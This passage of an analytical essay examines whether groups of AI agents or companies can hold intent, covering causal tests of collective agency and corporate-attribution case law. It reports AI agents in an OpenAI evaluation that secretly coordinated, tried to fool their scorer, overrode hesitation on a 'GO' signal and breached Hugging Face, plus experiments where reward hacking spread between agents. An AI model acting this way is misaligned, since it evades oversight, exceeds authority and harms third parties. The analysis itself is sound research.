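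The detailed model finds an equilibrium among all 1,000 citizens, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. In the simple model, each country has a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how to convert changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers tested it on 500 new cases against a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before the change.

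They tried three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, money transfers give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country picks the median vote. Under the random dictator rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides. The table shows the average error, summed across the five countries.

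| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result was expected because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form the simple model assumes, but there was no such guarantee for median voting.

Treating countries as agents failed for the random dictator because nobody can predict from the citizens' preferences who will be chosen. This unpredictability also helps explain why the baseline error is almost four times as large as under the other rules. The failure has little to do with whether a dictatorship can pursue a goal. Once a dictator is in place, the country acts exactly as that person would, so a country with a permanent dictator would be easy to model as an agent.

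The two successes are weaker evidence than they look. The network receives the changes for all 1,000 citizens and produces one adjustable number for each country. Under the paper's equations, any five pollution levels can be reproduced by choosing the right five numbers. So with enough examples, almost any voting rule without a random element could pass, whether or not the countries behaved much like agents. A harder test would let each country's number depend only on its own citizens. The discursive dilemma also can't arise in the simulation, because each country votes on a single quantity. The researchers present the simulation as a proof of concept.

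### Testing the payments system

The company could run a similar test on its planner and three reviewers. Its simple model would treat these four as a single payer that puts invoices forward to the approver and aims to pay suppliers who have delivered and can receive the money. The company would first write down which changes it will make and what such a payer would do after each one, then make the changes in a safe copy of the system. The invented numbers below are for 100 invoices, of which the system normally puts forward 80.

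| Change | Prediction for a single payer | Prediction if nothing changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 20 suppliers with valid invoices close their accounts and send notices | 60 | 80 | 63 |
| The warehouse reports that 10 deliveries it had recorded never came | 70 | 80 | 72 |
| A different model replaces one reviewer | 80 | 80 | 78 |

The single-payer model's predictions are off by 7 invoices in total, compared with 27 for the assumption that nothing changes. Results like these would make it reasonable to treat the four models as one payer with that goal, at least for changes of this kind.

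But the company should also check whether one component determines what the system does. If the reviewers approve whatever the planner proposes, a model of the planner alone would make the same predictions as a model of the group, so there would be little reason to treat them as a group.

If the scaffold's resubmission code kept the results near 80 throughout, those results would also fit a system trying to clear the queue. Having the approver start refusing invoices with unsigned delivery records could distinguish the two. A system trying to clear the queue would look for signatures, while the code would keep resubmitting the invoices.

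### Choosing the mapping

The company has to decide what each change to a part means for the whole, so it could choose a mapping that gives the answer it wants. Forcing one reviewer to vote no, for example, has no obvious counterpart in a model with a single payer. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond put few restrictions on the mapping because they think any further restrictions should depend on the application. Beckers and Halpern had warned that choosing a separate mapping for interventions can hide essential differences between two models.

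The wrong kind of mapping can make a causal model impossible to refute. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) imagine that Sofia predicts what will happen if Omar intervenes on one quantity. When the result differs from her prediction, she objects that he must have changed something else as well. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under a rule like hers, no experiment can refute a causal model that fits ordinary observations. The company would make Sofia's mistake if it decided that the new reviewer must have changed the payer's goal because the result was surprising. It can avoid this by settling the mapping before the test.

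Research on neural networks suggests that a flexible mapping can be very misleading. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that for any neural network and any algorithm, some mapping will match the two, under fairly weak assumptions. They also found perfect matches between an algorithm for a language task and untrained models with random weights.

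Simpler mappings reduce this risk but don't remove it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) still found false matches in grammar and addition tasks when they allowed only linear mappings. A linear mapping can link the part of a network that registers a subject's gender to the part that makes the next verb singular or plural. Intervening through that mapping then makes gender seem to control the verb's number. Similarly, a group of models might pass the company's test because of how the company chose the mapping rather than how the models work together.

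Another objection is that the test looks only at behaviour. The philosophical paper *Explaining collective agency* argues against treating an organised group as a black box, and defends an account that draws on what its members believe and intend. The objection is weaker here than against a purely external test, because the experimenter has to change the parts and so needs to know something about them. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond also don't claim that rational, goal-driven behaviour is all that agency involves.

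### Groups of language models

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* only outlines how the test would apply to language models and includes no experiments on them. The framework describes policies that have settled into an equilibrium, but AI agents that are still learning from one another may never reach one, and their strategies can cycle.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) provides some experimental evidence from a different kind of test, in which groups of ten AI agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. If all ten react the same way, the total keeps jumping from one side of the target to the other, so they need to behave differently from one another.

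Riedl measured how much information about the group's future the members' guesses contained when combined that no single member's guesses contained. Groups with plain instructions scored well on this measure but coordinated poorly. Giving each AI agent a persona produced stable differences between the members. Those differences helped the group toward its shared target only when the instructions also told the agents to think about what the others might do.

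*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends measures of this type for claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts. But the groups with plain instructions show that a high score doesn't require members to work together towards a goal. To run a causal test in Riedl's game, a researcher could force one member to guess too high every time and check whether the other nine compensate, as a single player trying to hit the target would.

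## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

Riedl's groups had ten members and a target that the researcher had chosen. In July 2026, a much larger group formed without anyone planning it, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

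The most detailed account of how the agents organised themselves is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the investigation, two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. They had to leave most of the reading to AI models, so many of their figures are estimates.

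### How the group formed

Each AI agent had to exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these posted a request for help in a package store that all the runs shared. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

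The members soon found a shortcut to the flags, but they believed that OpenAI's automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for a general way to fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer made no such check, so this work had no effect on their scores.

About ten hours after the first message, a new AI agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the successor began assigning work, reasoning that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything". METR estimates that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Many recipients delegated their work further. In a random sample of 30 AI agents, nine had received work that originated with the successor.

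Members also developed rules for sharing equipment. Each item had an "owner" in charge of it, and members used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block an action. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. A teammate had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate checked how long another member had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules worked less well when another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as consent.

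Some members risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. The successor appointed recruiters, who looked for AI agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that might end their runs. One recruit agreed, reasoning that it "should obey collective", but later tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another AI agent urged it to keep its commitment, arguing that its score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The recruit decided to go ahead, though METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

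The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for clues about the scorer. On 10 July an AI agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and early the next morning it found a way into the company's systems. Hundreds of members dropped other projects to join in, and over 90% of the 533 AI agents active on the board in this period took part. The successor sent some assignments but did not lead the attack. One of the main coordinators was an AI agent that had gained deeper access that afternoon.

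### Who settled the attack?

Under the NESS test, the founder of the board contributed to the attack, but if it had kept quiet, the AI agents would probably have used another board. Other AI agents in the same test had set up a different board about five hours earlier, and OpenAI found similar messages in training runs from May. In early July, OpenAI's staff rebuilt the package store after an outage, which happened to erase the existing board, but the AI agents had new ones by 8 July. Two AI agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes separately. The first mailbox never received a message, but the second agent came up with the idea about five hours later and it spread.

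The AI agent that found both the credentials and the way in has a better claim to have been the one that decided. It may have determined when the attack began. But it was apparently carrying out another member's request, and hundreds of other agents could have done the same kind of search, so nobody can tell whether the attack would have happened without this agent.

The coordinators seem to have had more influence over who did what than over whether the attack took place. METR used an AI model to classify why 100 AI agents joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were responding to an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Most had several reasons, and METR did not check the classifications in detail. The attack faded after the eleven coordinators that METR's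 analysis ranked as most important stopped running early on 12 July. But a large share of the other members stopped at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish, so this doesn't show that the attack depended on its coordinators.

The agents used the group's conventions to decide on some individual actions. One agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because it considered this unauthorised. When another member posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. In a different exchange, an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. Another vetoed this as manipulative, and the first obeyed. But METR describes no vote on whether to attack Hugging Face in the first place.

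Training helps explain why so many AI agents responded alike. About 95% of those involved were copies of one research model. OpenAI reports that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to this model, and that the training reinforced the cheating. But training did not determine what every copy would do, since some agents read the board and refused to take part.

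The scaffold mattered as well. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting these tasks, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions. OpenAI does not name the model it tested, so the figure may not apply to the model behind the attack.

OpenAI's own choices pass the but-for test most clearly. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI let AI agents keep trying for days, connected them to the same package store, and did not apply the monitoring it used on much of its other work. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. One internal team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders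 who handled the July outage did not know how significant it was.

People at OpenAI could therefore have prevented the attack at several points, whether or not anyone there had the kind of intent criminal law requires. No single AI agent clearly had that power. Most of the 700 agents were like the mills on the polluted creek. Each contributed, but the attack would still have gone ahead if that one agent had not taken part.

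### Was the collective an agent?

The first five conditions in the table come from List and Pettit's theory, and the last is the causal test.

| Condition | Evidence from July | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It represents its situation | Shared findings guided hundreds of members | Met |
| It has a goal of its own | Members worked on fooling the scorer, but nearly all wanted this for themselves | Undecided |
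| It can act on both | Members achieved things together that none could have achieved alone | Met |
| Its judgments fit together | It had no common way to resolve conflicts | Unmet |
| It stays consistent over time | Projects outlived members, but the investigation covers only a few days | Undecided |
| A single-agent model predicts what it does after changes | Nobody made planned changes and compared the results | Undecided |

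Members corrected one another, so the group's shared picture was more than a collection of messages. When their machines kept restarting, they first blamed memory errors. They dropped this theory after others reported restarts without heavy memory use, and one member built a system to record when the restarts happened. But the group never corrected its most important false belief, which was about the scorer. An agent can act on a false belief, so this failure counts against the group's judgement more than against its agency.

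The capacity to act is clearest in the experiments that put members' own tasks at risk. Some produced information only after the AI agent that set them up had shut down, so that agent could not have used the results, though others could.

The collective's weakest point is coherence. Unlike the payments system, it had no rule for identifying which decisions were its own. A HOLD worked only if others respected it. One member complained that another's programs were blocking its work and that requests to pause them had gone unanswered. OpenAI concludes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". People and companies aren't perfectly coherent either, but a company usually has a procedure for deciding which of two conflicting instructions stands.

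Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that the AI agents handed their work to two later generations, which is some evidence of continuity. Projects could therefore survive a complete change of members, but this doesn't show that the later groups treated the earlier groups' decisions as binding, which List and Pettit's example of the political party requires.

A few things changed during the events that can be used for the causal test. A single agent looking for information about the scorer would have moved its effort to Hugging Face when a way in appeared, and looked elsewhere after losing access. The members did both, but several hundred separate AI agents that each wanted the same information would have done so too.

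A better experiment would separate the group's interest from a member's. In a safe copy of the test, researchers could give one member a task it can solve and see whether it keeps working on the scorer for the others. The risky experiments in the record come closest to this, but several recruits believed they had already ruined their own chances, so they were giving up little. One agent removed its own experiment minutes before submitting because the risk to its task seemed too great.

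The proof about fixed policies in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* also cannot rule out a group agent here, because the members may have changed their policies as they read new messages.

### More than a crowd?

In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) calls the collective the Board to distinguish it from the message board its members used. According to Grinbaum, nobody created the Board deliberately, it persisted as members came and went, it was one thing with different roles inside it, and its demands gave members reasons to act. These features establish "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation".

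Philosophers call this self-transcendence, meaning that individuals together produce an order that then constrains them as if it came from outside. On this account, leadership is a function that the network produces and that different members can take on. Grinbaum stops short of calling the Board a corporate agent because it had no stable membership, no unified decision-making procedure and no way to hold it responsible. Grinbaum says that queues and markets also constrain the people who make them up, and few people would call a queue an agent, so the claim is modest.

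Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) went further, describing a "sprawling hierarchy" in which a "new boss" assigned jobs. That boss was the successor, which sent about one assignment in ten. Grinbaum compares such press reports to an ancient Jewish story in which 200 angels become a group in a single moment by swearing an oath on Mount Hermon. The July records contain no founding oath, only many small acts such as copying a convention or accepting a task. Grinbaum also warns that if the Board is treated as the main character, the people who designed and supervised the AI systems may receive less scrutiny.

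A sceptic would say there was no Board, only many copies of one model with the same incentive. Fourie cites Lewis, a philosopher of the 1940s, who held that talk of collective agency is at most shorthand for many individual acts. The July evidence fits this view. Nearly all the participants were the same model, and many faced the same obstacle. They also often understood messages that seem too cryptic for an outsider, which METR suggests was because they were similar models doing similar work.

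It is unclear how many AI agents there were, because one could count 1,200 runs, two models or one coalition. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls such things "fuzzy AI entities" and proposes a legal entity that could represent anything from a single running copy to a coalition of different models.

The shared incentive explains well why AI agents joined the attack, but it explains less well why one waited for an absent owner, or why another overcame its doubts when it read "GO". Those actions make sense only if we also consider the conventions. An individualist can treat these as rules that each AI agent accepted, as Ludwig does for committees. So Grinbaum is right that the group was more than an aggregate, but we don't need to posit an additional agent to explain the record.

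### How cheating spreads between AI agents

One AI agent in the July attack acknowledged that it was going beyond its task but continued because, it said, the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Experiments also show how much peers can matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents and six models, recording each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

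The AI agents received programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. They could submit an honest solution anyway, report the fault, or, against their instructions, cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

Vaid then put AI agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents cheated. They did so because of a sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, not because they were in a team. Agents working alone with this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while members of teams without it cheated in 4 of 68. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared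 with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 AI agents that then saw them cheated too. A teammate's warning reduced cheating to 20% when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but only to 82% when it was marked as accepted.

In larger networks of 256 AI agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network and left all submissions unlabelled. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating spread without coordinators or assignments, which supports the sceptic's point that a large group can start behaving alike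 without becoming an agent.

A model that rarely cheats when tested alone can therefore cheat nearly every time after reading a colleague's work. A company could miss this if it tested its reviewing models separately but later let them see one another's verdicts. Vaid recommends that evaluators show models the graded work of others. The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

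The spread of cheating also depended on the task. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 AI agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the rates for a panel that checks invoices could be quite different.

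## Corporate intent found in people

Many laws hold a person liable only if they knew or intended something, or were dishonest. Bant explains in *Catching the corporate conscience* that these rules generally apply to companies too, both in criminal law and in civil claims such as deceit, even though a company has no natural mind. Without a way to find a company's state of mind, courts could never convict a company of fraud. They could drop the requirement for companies, but a fraud conviction would then no longer show that anyone had been dishonest.

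Courts decide what a company intended by using rules of attribution, which determine whose acts and states of mind count as the company's own. English and American courts have mostly looked for intent in people, but they disagree about how senior those people must be and whether one person must have the whole guilty state of mind.

The payments system shows why this matters. Suppose that a regulator suspends the packaging firm, and that a law makes it a crime to knowingly pay a suspended supplier. A procurement clerk reads the notice and records the suspension in the database that the retrieval system searches. The clerk has nothing to do with payments and doesn't know that an invoice is due. Retrieval passes the record to the planner, which ignores it and proposes the $12,000 payment. The approver's screen doesn't mention the suspension, and she clicks "approve". Did the company know that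 the supplier was suspended, and did it intend the payment?

### The directing mind

The traditional English answer comes from a 1915 shipping case, *Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum*. A lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018) describes how a ship's engines failed because of poor maintenance, and the ship ran aground and lost its cargo. The House of Lords had to decide whether the loss had happened without the "actual fault" of the owner, a company. It found the company's fault in the man who directed it, Mr Lennard. Lawyers call this approach identification, because it treats a few senior people as the company itself rather than as people working for it.

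The leading case on identification began in September 1969, when a Tesco shop in Northwich displayed a poster offering packets of Radiant washing powder for 2s 11d, a shilling less than usual. When the reduced packets ran out, an assistant put out ordinary ones at 3s 11d and didn't tell the manager, Mr Clement. Clement hadn't checked the shelf, but he had written "All special offers O.K." in the shop's record book that morning. A pensioner who was charged the full price complained, and magistrates fined Tesco £25.

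The offence didn't require intent, but Tesco had a defence if the mistake was due to "another person" and the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that Clement was another person. Tesco had trained him, given him written instructions and sent an inspector every week. The judges accepted these as reasonable precautions, and Tesco won its appeal.

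Lord Reid explained that a person who directs a company is "acting as the company" and that their mind is the company's mind. Such people are normally the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers. Subordinates don't count, even if they have some discretion, unless the board has delegated part of its own functions to them and left them free to act without instructions. A branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director stood between Clement and the board.

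The decision drew criticism within weeks. According to Hansard (1971), the record of debates in Parliament, one MP complained that nobody had expected a large business to escape by blaming one of its managers. The minister replied that the decision had not significantly weakened the law.

Identification also protected companies accused of crimes that do require intent. *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (Horder, 2025) describes the case of Andrews Wetherfoil, a company whose managing director, technical director and housing manager had all taken part in corrupt deals. The Court of Appeal quashed the company's conviction. It held that being a "high executive" was not enough, and that a court had to establish whether each person had the status and authority to be treated as the company itself.

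By this test, our company did not know about the suspension. The clerk knew but was too junior to count, and the finance director, who might count, had never heard of it. The director intended the company to pay valid invoices, but that general policy hardly amounts to an intention to pay this one.

### Whose knowledge a particular law is about

In 1990, two investment managers in Hong Kong, Koo and Ng, joined a scheme to take over a cash-rich New Zealand company and use its assets for their own purposes. They paid for a 49% stake with money that their employer, Meridian, managed for others. This briefly made Meridian a substantial shareholder, and New Zealand law required substantial shareholders to give notice of their holdings once they knew about them. Meridian gave no notice, because its board and managing director did not know what Koo and Ng had done.

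New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that Meridian knew because Koo was its directing mind. The Privy Council reached the same result for different reasons in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). A company's constitution and the ordinary law of agency usually determine whose acts count as the company's. If those rules would defeat the purpose of a particular law, the court has to work out whose knowledge that law was meant to treat as the company's. In this case, it was the knowledge of the person who had acquired the shares with the company's authority, whether or not he was its directing mind. Otherwise, a company could avoid giving notice by leaving its share dealing to managers and asking no questions.

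Lord Hoffmann, who gave the judgment, wrote in a passage quoted by Horder that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only the rules of attribution. An employee's knowledge counts as the company's only if the law in question, properly interpreted, requires it.

For our imaginary law, the closest equivalent to Koo is the approver, who makes the payment with the company's authority. The approver intended to pay the packaging firm but did not know about the suspension, so the company intended the payment but did not know the fact that made it a crime. A court might instead decide that the law is aimed at whoever keeps the list of suppliers, in which case the clerk's knowledge would be enough. Nobody could be sure before the court ruled. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2021) makes this criticism of *Meridian*, which most judges and commentators have accepted. It may produce just results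 in individual cases, but it gives judges and litigants too little guidance.

### Senior managers

In 2023, the UK Parliament extended the identification doctrine to people below the board. Under section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act, if a senior manager committed an economic crime while acting within their actual or apparent authority, the organisation was guilty too. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities.

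Parliament has since applied the test to all crimes. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) reports that section 250 of the Act, which replaced the 2023 version, came into force on 29 June 2026. The firm adds that a manager's real influence matters more than their job title, and that a company can be guilty even if it was the victim of its manager's crime. Baker McKenzie's *The new senior manager test* (2026) notes that the law applies to organisations of any size and that reasonable procedures to prevent crime are no defence.

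It is still unclear who counts. The Law Commission, which had set out the options for reform, thought the test would not usually cover the manager of an individual store. So Clement would probably still be "another person". But if a company published two newspapers, the Commission expected the senior management of each to count. Horder asks whether the answer would change if the company owned a string of local papers, since each editor would be doing essentially the same job.

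The finance director in our example is probably a senior manager. If the director had learned of the suspension and let the payment go ahead, the company would be guilty even if everyone else on the board was unaware. But the director did not know, and the clerk and the approver are too junior to count. The new test lowers the rank required, but one person of that rank must still have committed the crime.

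### Any employee

American federal courts don't require the employee to be senior. In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates that managers in its freight department had paid to a sugar company. Justice Day saw "no good reason" why a corporation should not answer for the knowledge and purposes of agents acting within their authority. Otherwise, he wrote, many offences might go unpunished.

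Under the doctrine of respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and to benefit the company, the company has committed it too. Horder points out that this can apply even if the employee broke company policy or disobeyed a superior. English law also holds employers liable for what their employees do, but mainly in civil cases and for offences that require no guilty state of mind.

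Under this doctrine, the approver's intention to pay is the company's intention. If she had seen the suspension record, even as a junior employee, the company would have knowingly paid a suspended supplier. But she didn't see it, and the clerk who knew about the suspension didn't make the payment. Neither of them committed the crime, so no crime can be attributed to the company.

### Adding up what employees know

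In the United States, the First Circuit dealt with a similar split in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report any customer's cash transaction of more than $10,000. Quimbee's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A* describes how a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than that on 31 occasions, each time by cashing two to four cheques for smaller amounts. The bank filed no reports at the time. An employee who knew about the withdrawals might not have known that the bank had to report them, while others knew the rule but did not know about the withdrawals.

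The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew. The appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, the decision also means a company can be found to have broken the law wilfully if it was flagrantly indifferent to its legal duties.

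This is the first doctrine under which our company knew it was paying a suspended supplier. The clerk knew that the packaging firm was suspended, the approver knew that the company was paying it, and the doctrine combines the two. But it combines only what employees know. If software had copied the regulator's notice into the database and nobody had read it, the clerk would have had no knowledge to add, and the planner couldn't supply it because it isn't an employee. A court could decide that a company knows whatever is in its records, but that would go further than combining people's knowledge.

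Later American courts have been wary of treating employees' combined knowledge as the company's, especially in fraud cases. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), a federal appeals court looked at the state of mind of the officials responsible for a misleading statement, not at what the company's staff collectively knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another federal appeals court set aside a verdict that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims for payment, because the instructions had allowed the jury to find that the company knew by combining facts that different employees knew innocently.

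An English judge recently rejected the same step in a dispute over a company sale. In December 2021, Johnson Matthey sold its health business, which made ingredients for medicines, to Veranova. The contract included a warranty, or promise, that the business was not renegotiating any key contract on terms that would harm it. But a major customer paying $16 a gram for one ingredient had received a rival offer of about $8 and had used its right to ask for a matching price. The judge found the warranty false, but the contract allowed Veranova to claim only if the breach arose from fraud or wilful misconduct.

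In *Veranova Bidco LP v Johnson Matthey plc* (2026), Veranova mainly argued that it was enough for any one of four senior executives to have known the facts that made the warranty false. Dias rejected this. If one person knows the facts but not the warranty, and another knows the warranty but not the facts, both are honest, and combining what they know doesn't make the company dishonest. At least one person whose state of mind counts as the company's must know the facts and know enough about the warranty to see that they matter. That person must also know that the warranty is false, or not care whether it is. Someone who doesn't care at all what warranties the company gives may also be dishonest in this sense.

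The chief executive, Robert MacLeod, knew about the rival offer. But the sale involved nearly 100 documents, and he remembered the signing meeting lasting no more than 15 minutes. Dias was not persuaded that anyone had briefed him on this warranty. MacLeod had trusted the lawyers and his own staff to make any necessary disclosures. Dias thought MacLeod might have been negligent, but negligence is not fraud. None of the other three executives met the test either.

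The decision may not be final. Ireland (2026), in *Corporate Dishonesty*, reports that the judge accepted there was no clear authority on the point and gave permission to appeal. Ireland suggests that an appeal court could use what one officer knew to help decide whether another was reckless. In practice, that might differ little from combining their knowledge. Companies can also agree on a different rule. In another case decided in 2026, a sale contract treated the knowledge of certain named people as the seller's own, and the judge read this as allowing their knowledge to be combined.

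Suppose each click on "approve" in the payments system also sends the bank a statement that the supplier is not suspended. The approver believes the statement, and the clerk doesn't know about it. The company has told the bank something false, but under *Veranova* it has not committed fraud, because neither person is dishonest. If the approver didn't care whether the statement was true, she might be reckless. But most approvers who click through hundreds of requests probably assume that the earlier checks work. That assumption is closer to MacLeod's reliance on his lawyers, and more likely to be careless than dishonest.

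The table shows whether the company would count as knowingly paying a suspended supplier, depending on who had read the regulator's notice. The *Meridian* column assumes that the law is aimed at whoever makes the payment.

| Only person who knew | Directing mind | *Meridian* | Senior manager test | Respondeat superior | Collective knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | No | No | No | No |
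| Procurement clerk | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Approver | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Finance director, who let the payment go ahead | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Does serious guilt need a guilty person?

The legal scholar James Gobert wrote in 1994 that identification "works best in cases where it is needed least". In a one-person business, the owner reads the regulator's notice and pays the invoice, so the company knew. In a large company, different people do these jobs, and what they know may never reach the board. Bant, who would instead look for a company's state of mind in its systems, adds that automated payment systems make the problem worse because people may be barely involved in each payment.

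Large companies are too important to treat as exceptions. Horder reports that only about 8,000 of the UK's 5.5 million businesses had 250 or more employees in 2022, but they accounted for nearly half of all business turnover. The senior manager test can make a company liable only when a senior manager commits the crime.

The main argument on the other side is that a serious conviction should mean that somebody did something seriously wrong. In the Tesco case, Lord Morris remarked that criminal courts do not generally punish people for the misdeeds of others. Horder develops this into an argument about fair labelling, the principle that the name of an offence should accurately describe what the offender did. He doubts that it is fair to call a company corrupt when a manager bribes a customer just after the board has reminded all its managers that it will not tolerate corruption. He also warns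 that the senior manager test gives companies a reason to cover up their managers' crimes.

Dias worried about a different kind of mislabelling, because if courts could combine innocent people's knowledge to produce fraud, the difference between fraud, negligence and innocence would largely disappear. She relied on an earlier case in which investors' money had gone into a huge Ponzi scheme. The claim against HSBC was essentially that the way its managers ran the bank meant nobody there noticed the scheme. The Court of Appeal held that this was negligence, not dishonesty.

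This argument is convincing about dishonesty, but less so about knowledge. Neither the clerk nor the approver tried to deceive anyone, so it would be misleading to call the company dishonest. But companies keep databases so that one employee can use what another has learned, and the clerk recorded the suspension so that other people and the software could act on it. If the company benefits from pooling its employees' knowledge, it is reasonable to treat it as having that knowledge even when the pooling fails, at least under laws that require knowledge but not dishonesty. Gobert's criticism is therefore stronger for offences like our imaginary one than for fraud.

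Horder partly agrees with Gobert, since he thinks identification really works only for companies of one or two people. He would instead convict companies of failing to prevent crimes. The 2023 Act created such an offence for fraud, but only for large organisations. A company has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. The offence describes the company's fault more accurately than calling it a fraudster would, and it applies however junior the employee was. But it requires someone to have committed fraud. A similar offence for payments to suspended suppliers would not cover our example, because neither the clerk nor the approver committed a crime for the company to prevent.

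## Corporate intent found in systems

No individual was guilty, but the company had built a payments system that could pay a suspended supplier without anyone noticing. Some judges and legal scholars think courts should look for a company's state of mind in systems like this one, as well as in the minds of its directors and employees.

Australia passed a law along these lines in 1995. Under section 12.3 of its Criminal Code, prosecutors can establish a company's fault by proving it had a "corporate culture" that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" breaches of the relevant law. A culture can be an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, throughout the company or only in the part where the events took place.

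According to Bant, the provision has profoundly affected how Australian companies try to comply with the law, but has largely failed as a way of holding them liable afterwards. It is unclear what evidence would prove a culture. Even if prosecutors proved one, they would still have to connect it to the state of mind that an offence requires. Emails joking about supplier checks might show that our company tolerated careless payments, but not that it knew about the packaging firm's suspension.

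### From a system to a state of mind

Bant's alternative, systems intentionality, holds that a company's systems, policies and practices both reveal and embody its state of mind. A system of conduct is an organised set of steps for producing some outcome, so a company that adopts one intends to do what the system does.

Bant compares such a system to a recipe. Someone who follows a cake recipe intends to make a cake, and we can tell this from the recipe without asking her. This is still true if she has a programmable food processor carry out the steps. By the same reasoning, a company doesn't lose its intention when it replaces employees with software.

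The system that a company really operates shows its intent. If the cook's "cake" recipe keeps producing pancakes and she starts selling them, she intends to make pancakes. A written policy against fraud matters little if experienced staff teach new ones to commit it. In a case about rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, a Barclays trader claimed that his mentors had taught him to ask colleagues for rates that suited his trades. British prosecutors charged individuals but concluded that they could not prosecute the bank because nobody senior enough was involved. Bant would use such employees mainly as witnesses to how the company works, which would also make it less likely that someone like our approver is blamed for a system she didn't design.

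The table shows how Bant derives four states of mind, and what each test implies for the payment to the suspended supplier.

| State of mind | What a court would look for | Suspended supplier |
|---|---|---|
| General intention, to do an act | The company operates a system that does it | The company intended to make the payment |
| Specific intention, to cause a result | The system is suited to causing the result, and always or usually does | Only if the system regularly pays suspended suppliers |
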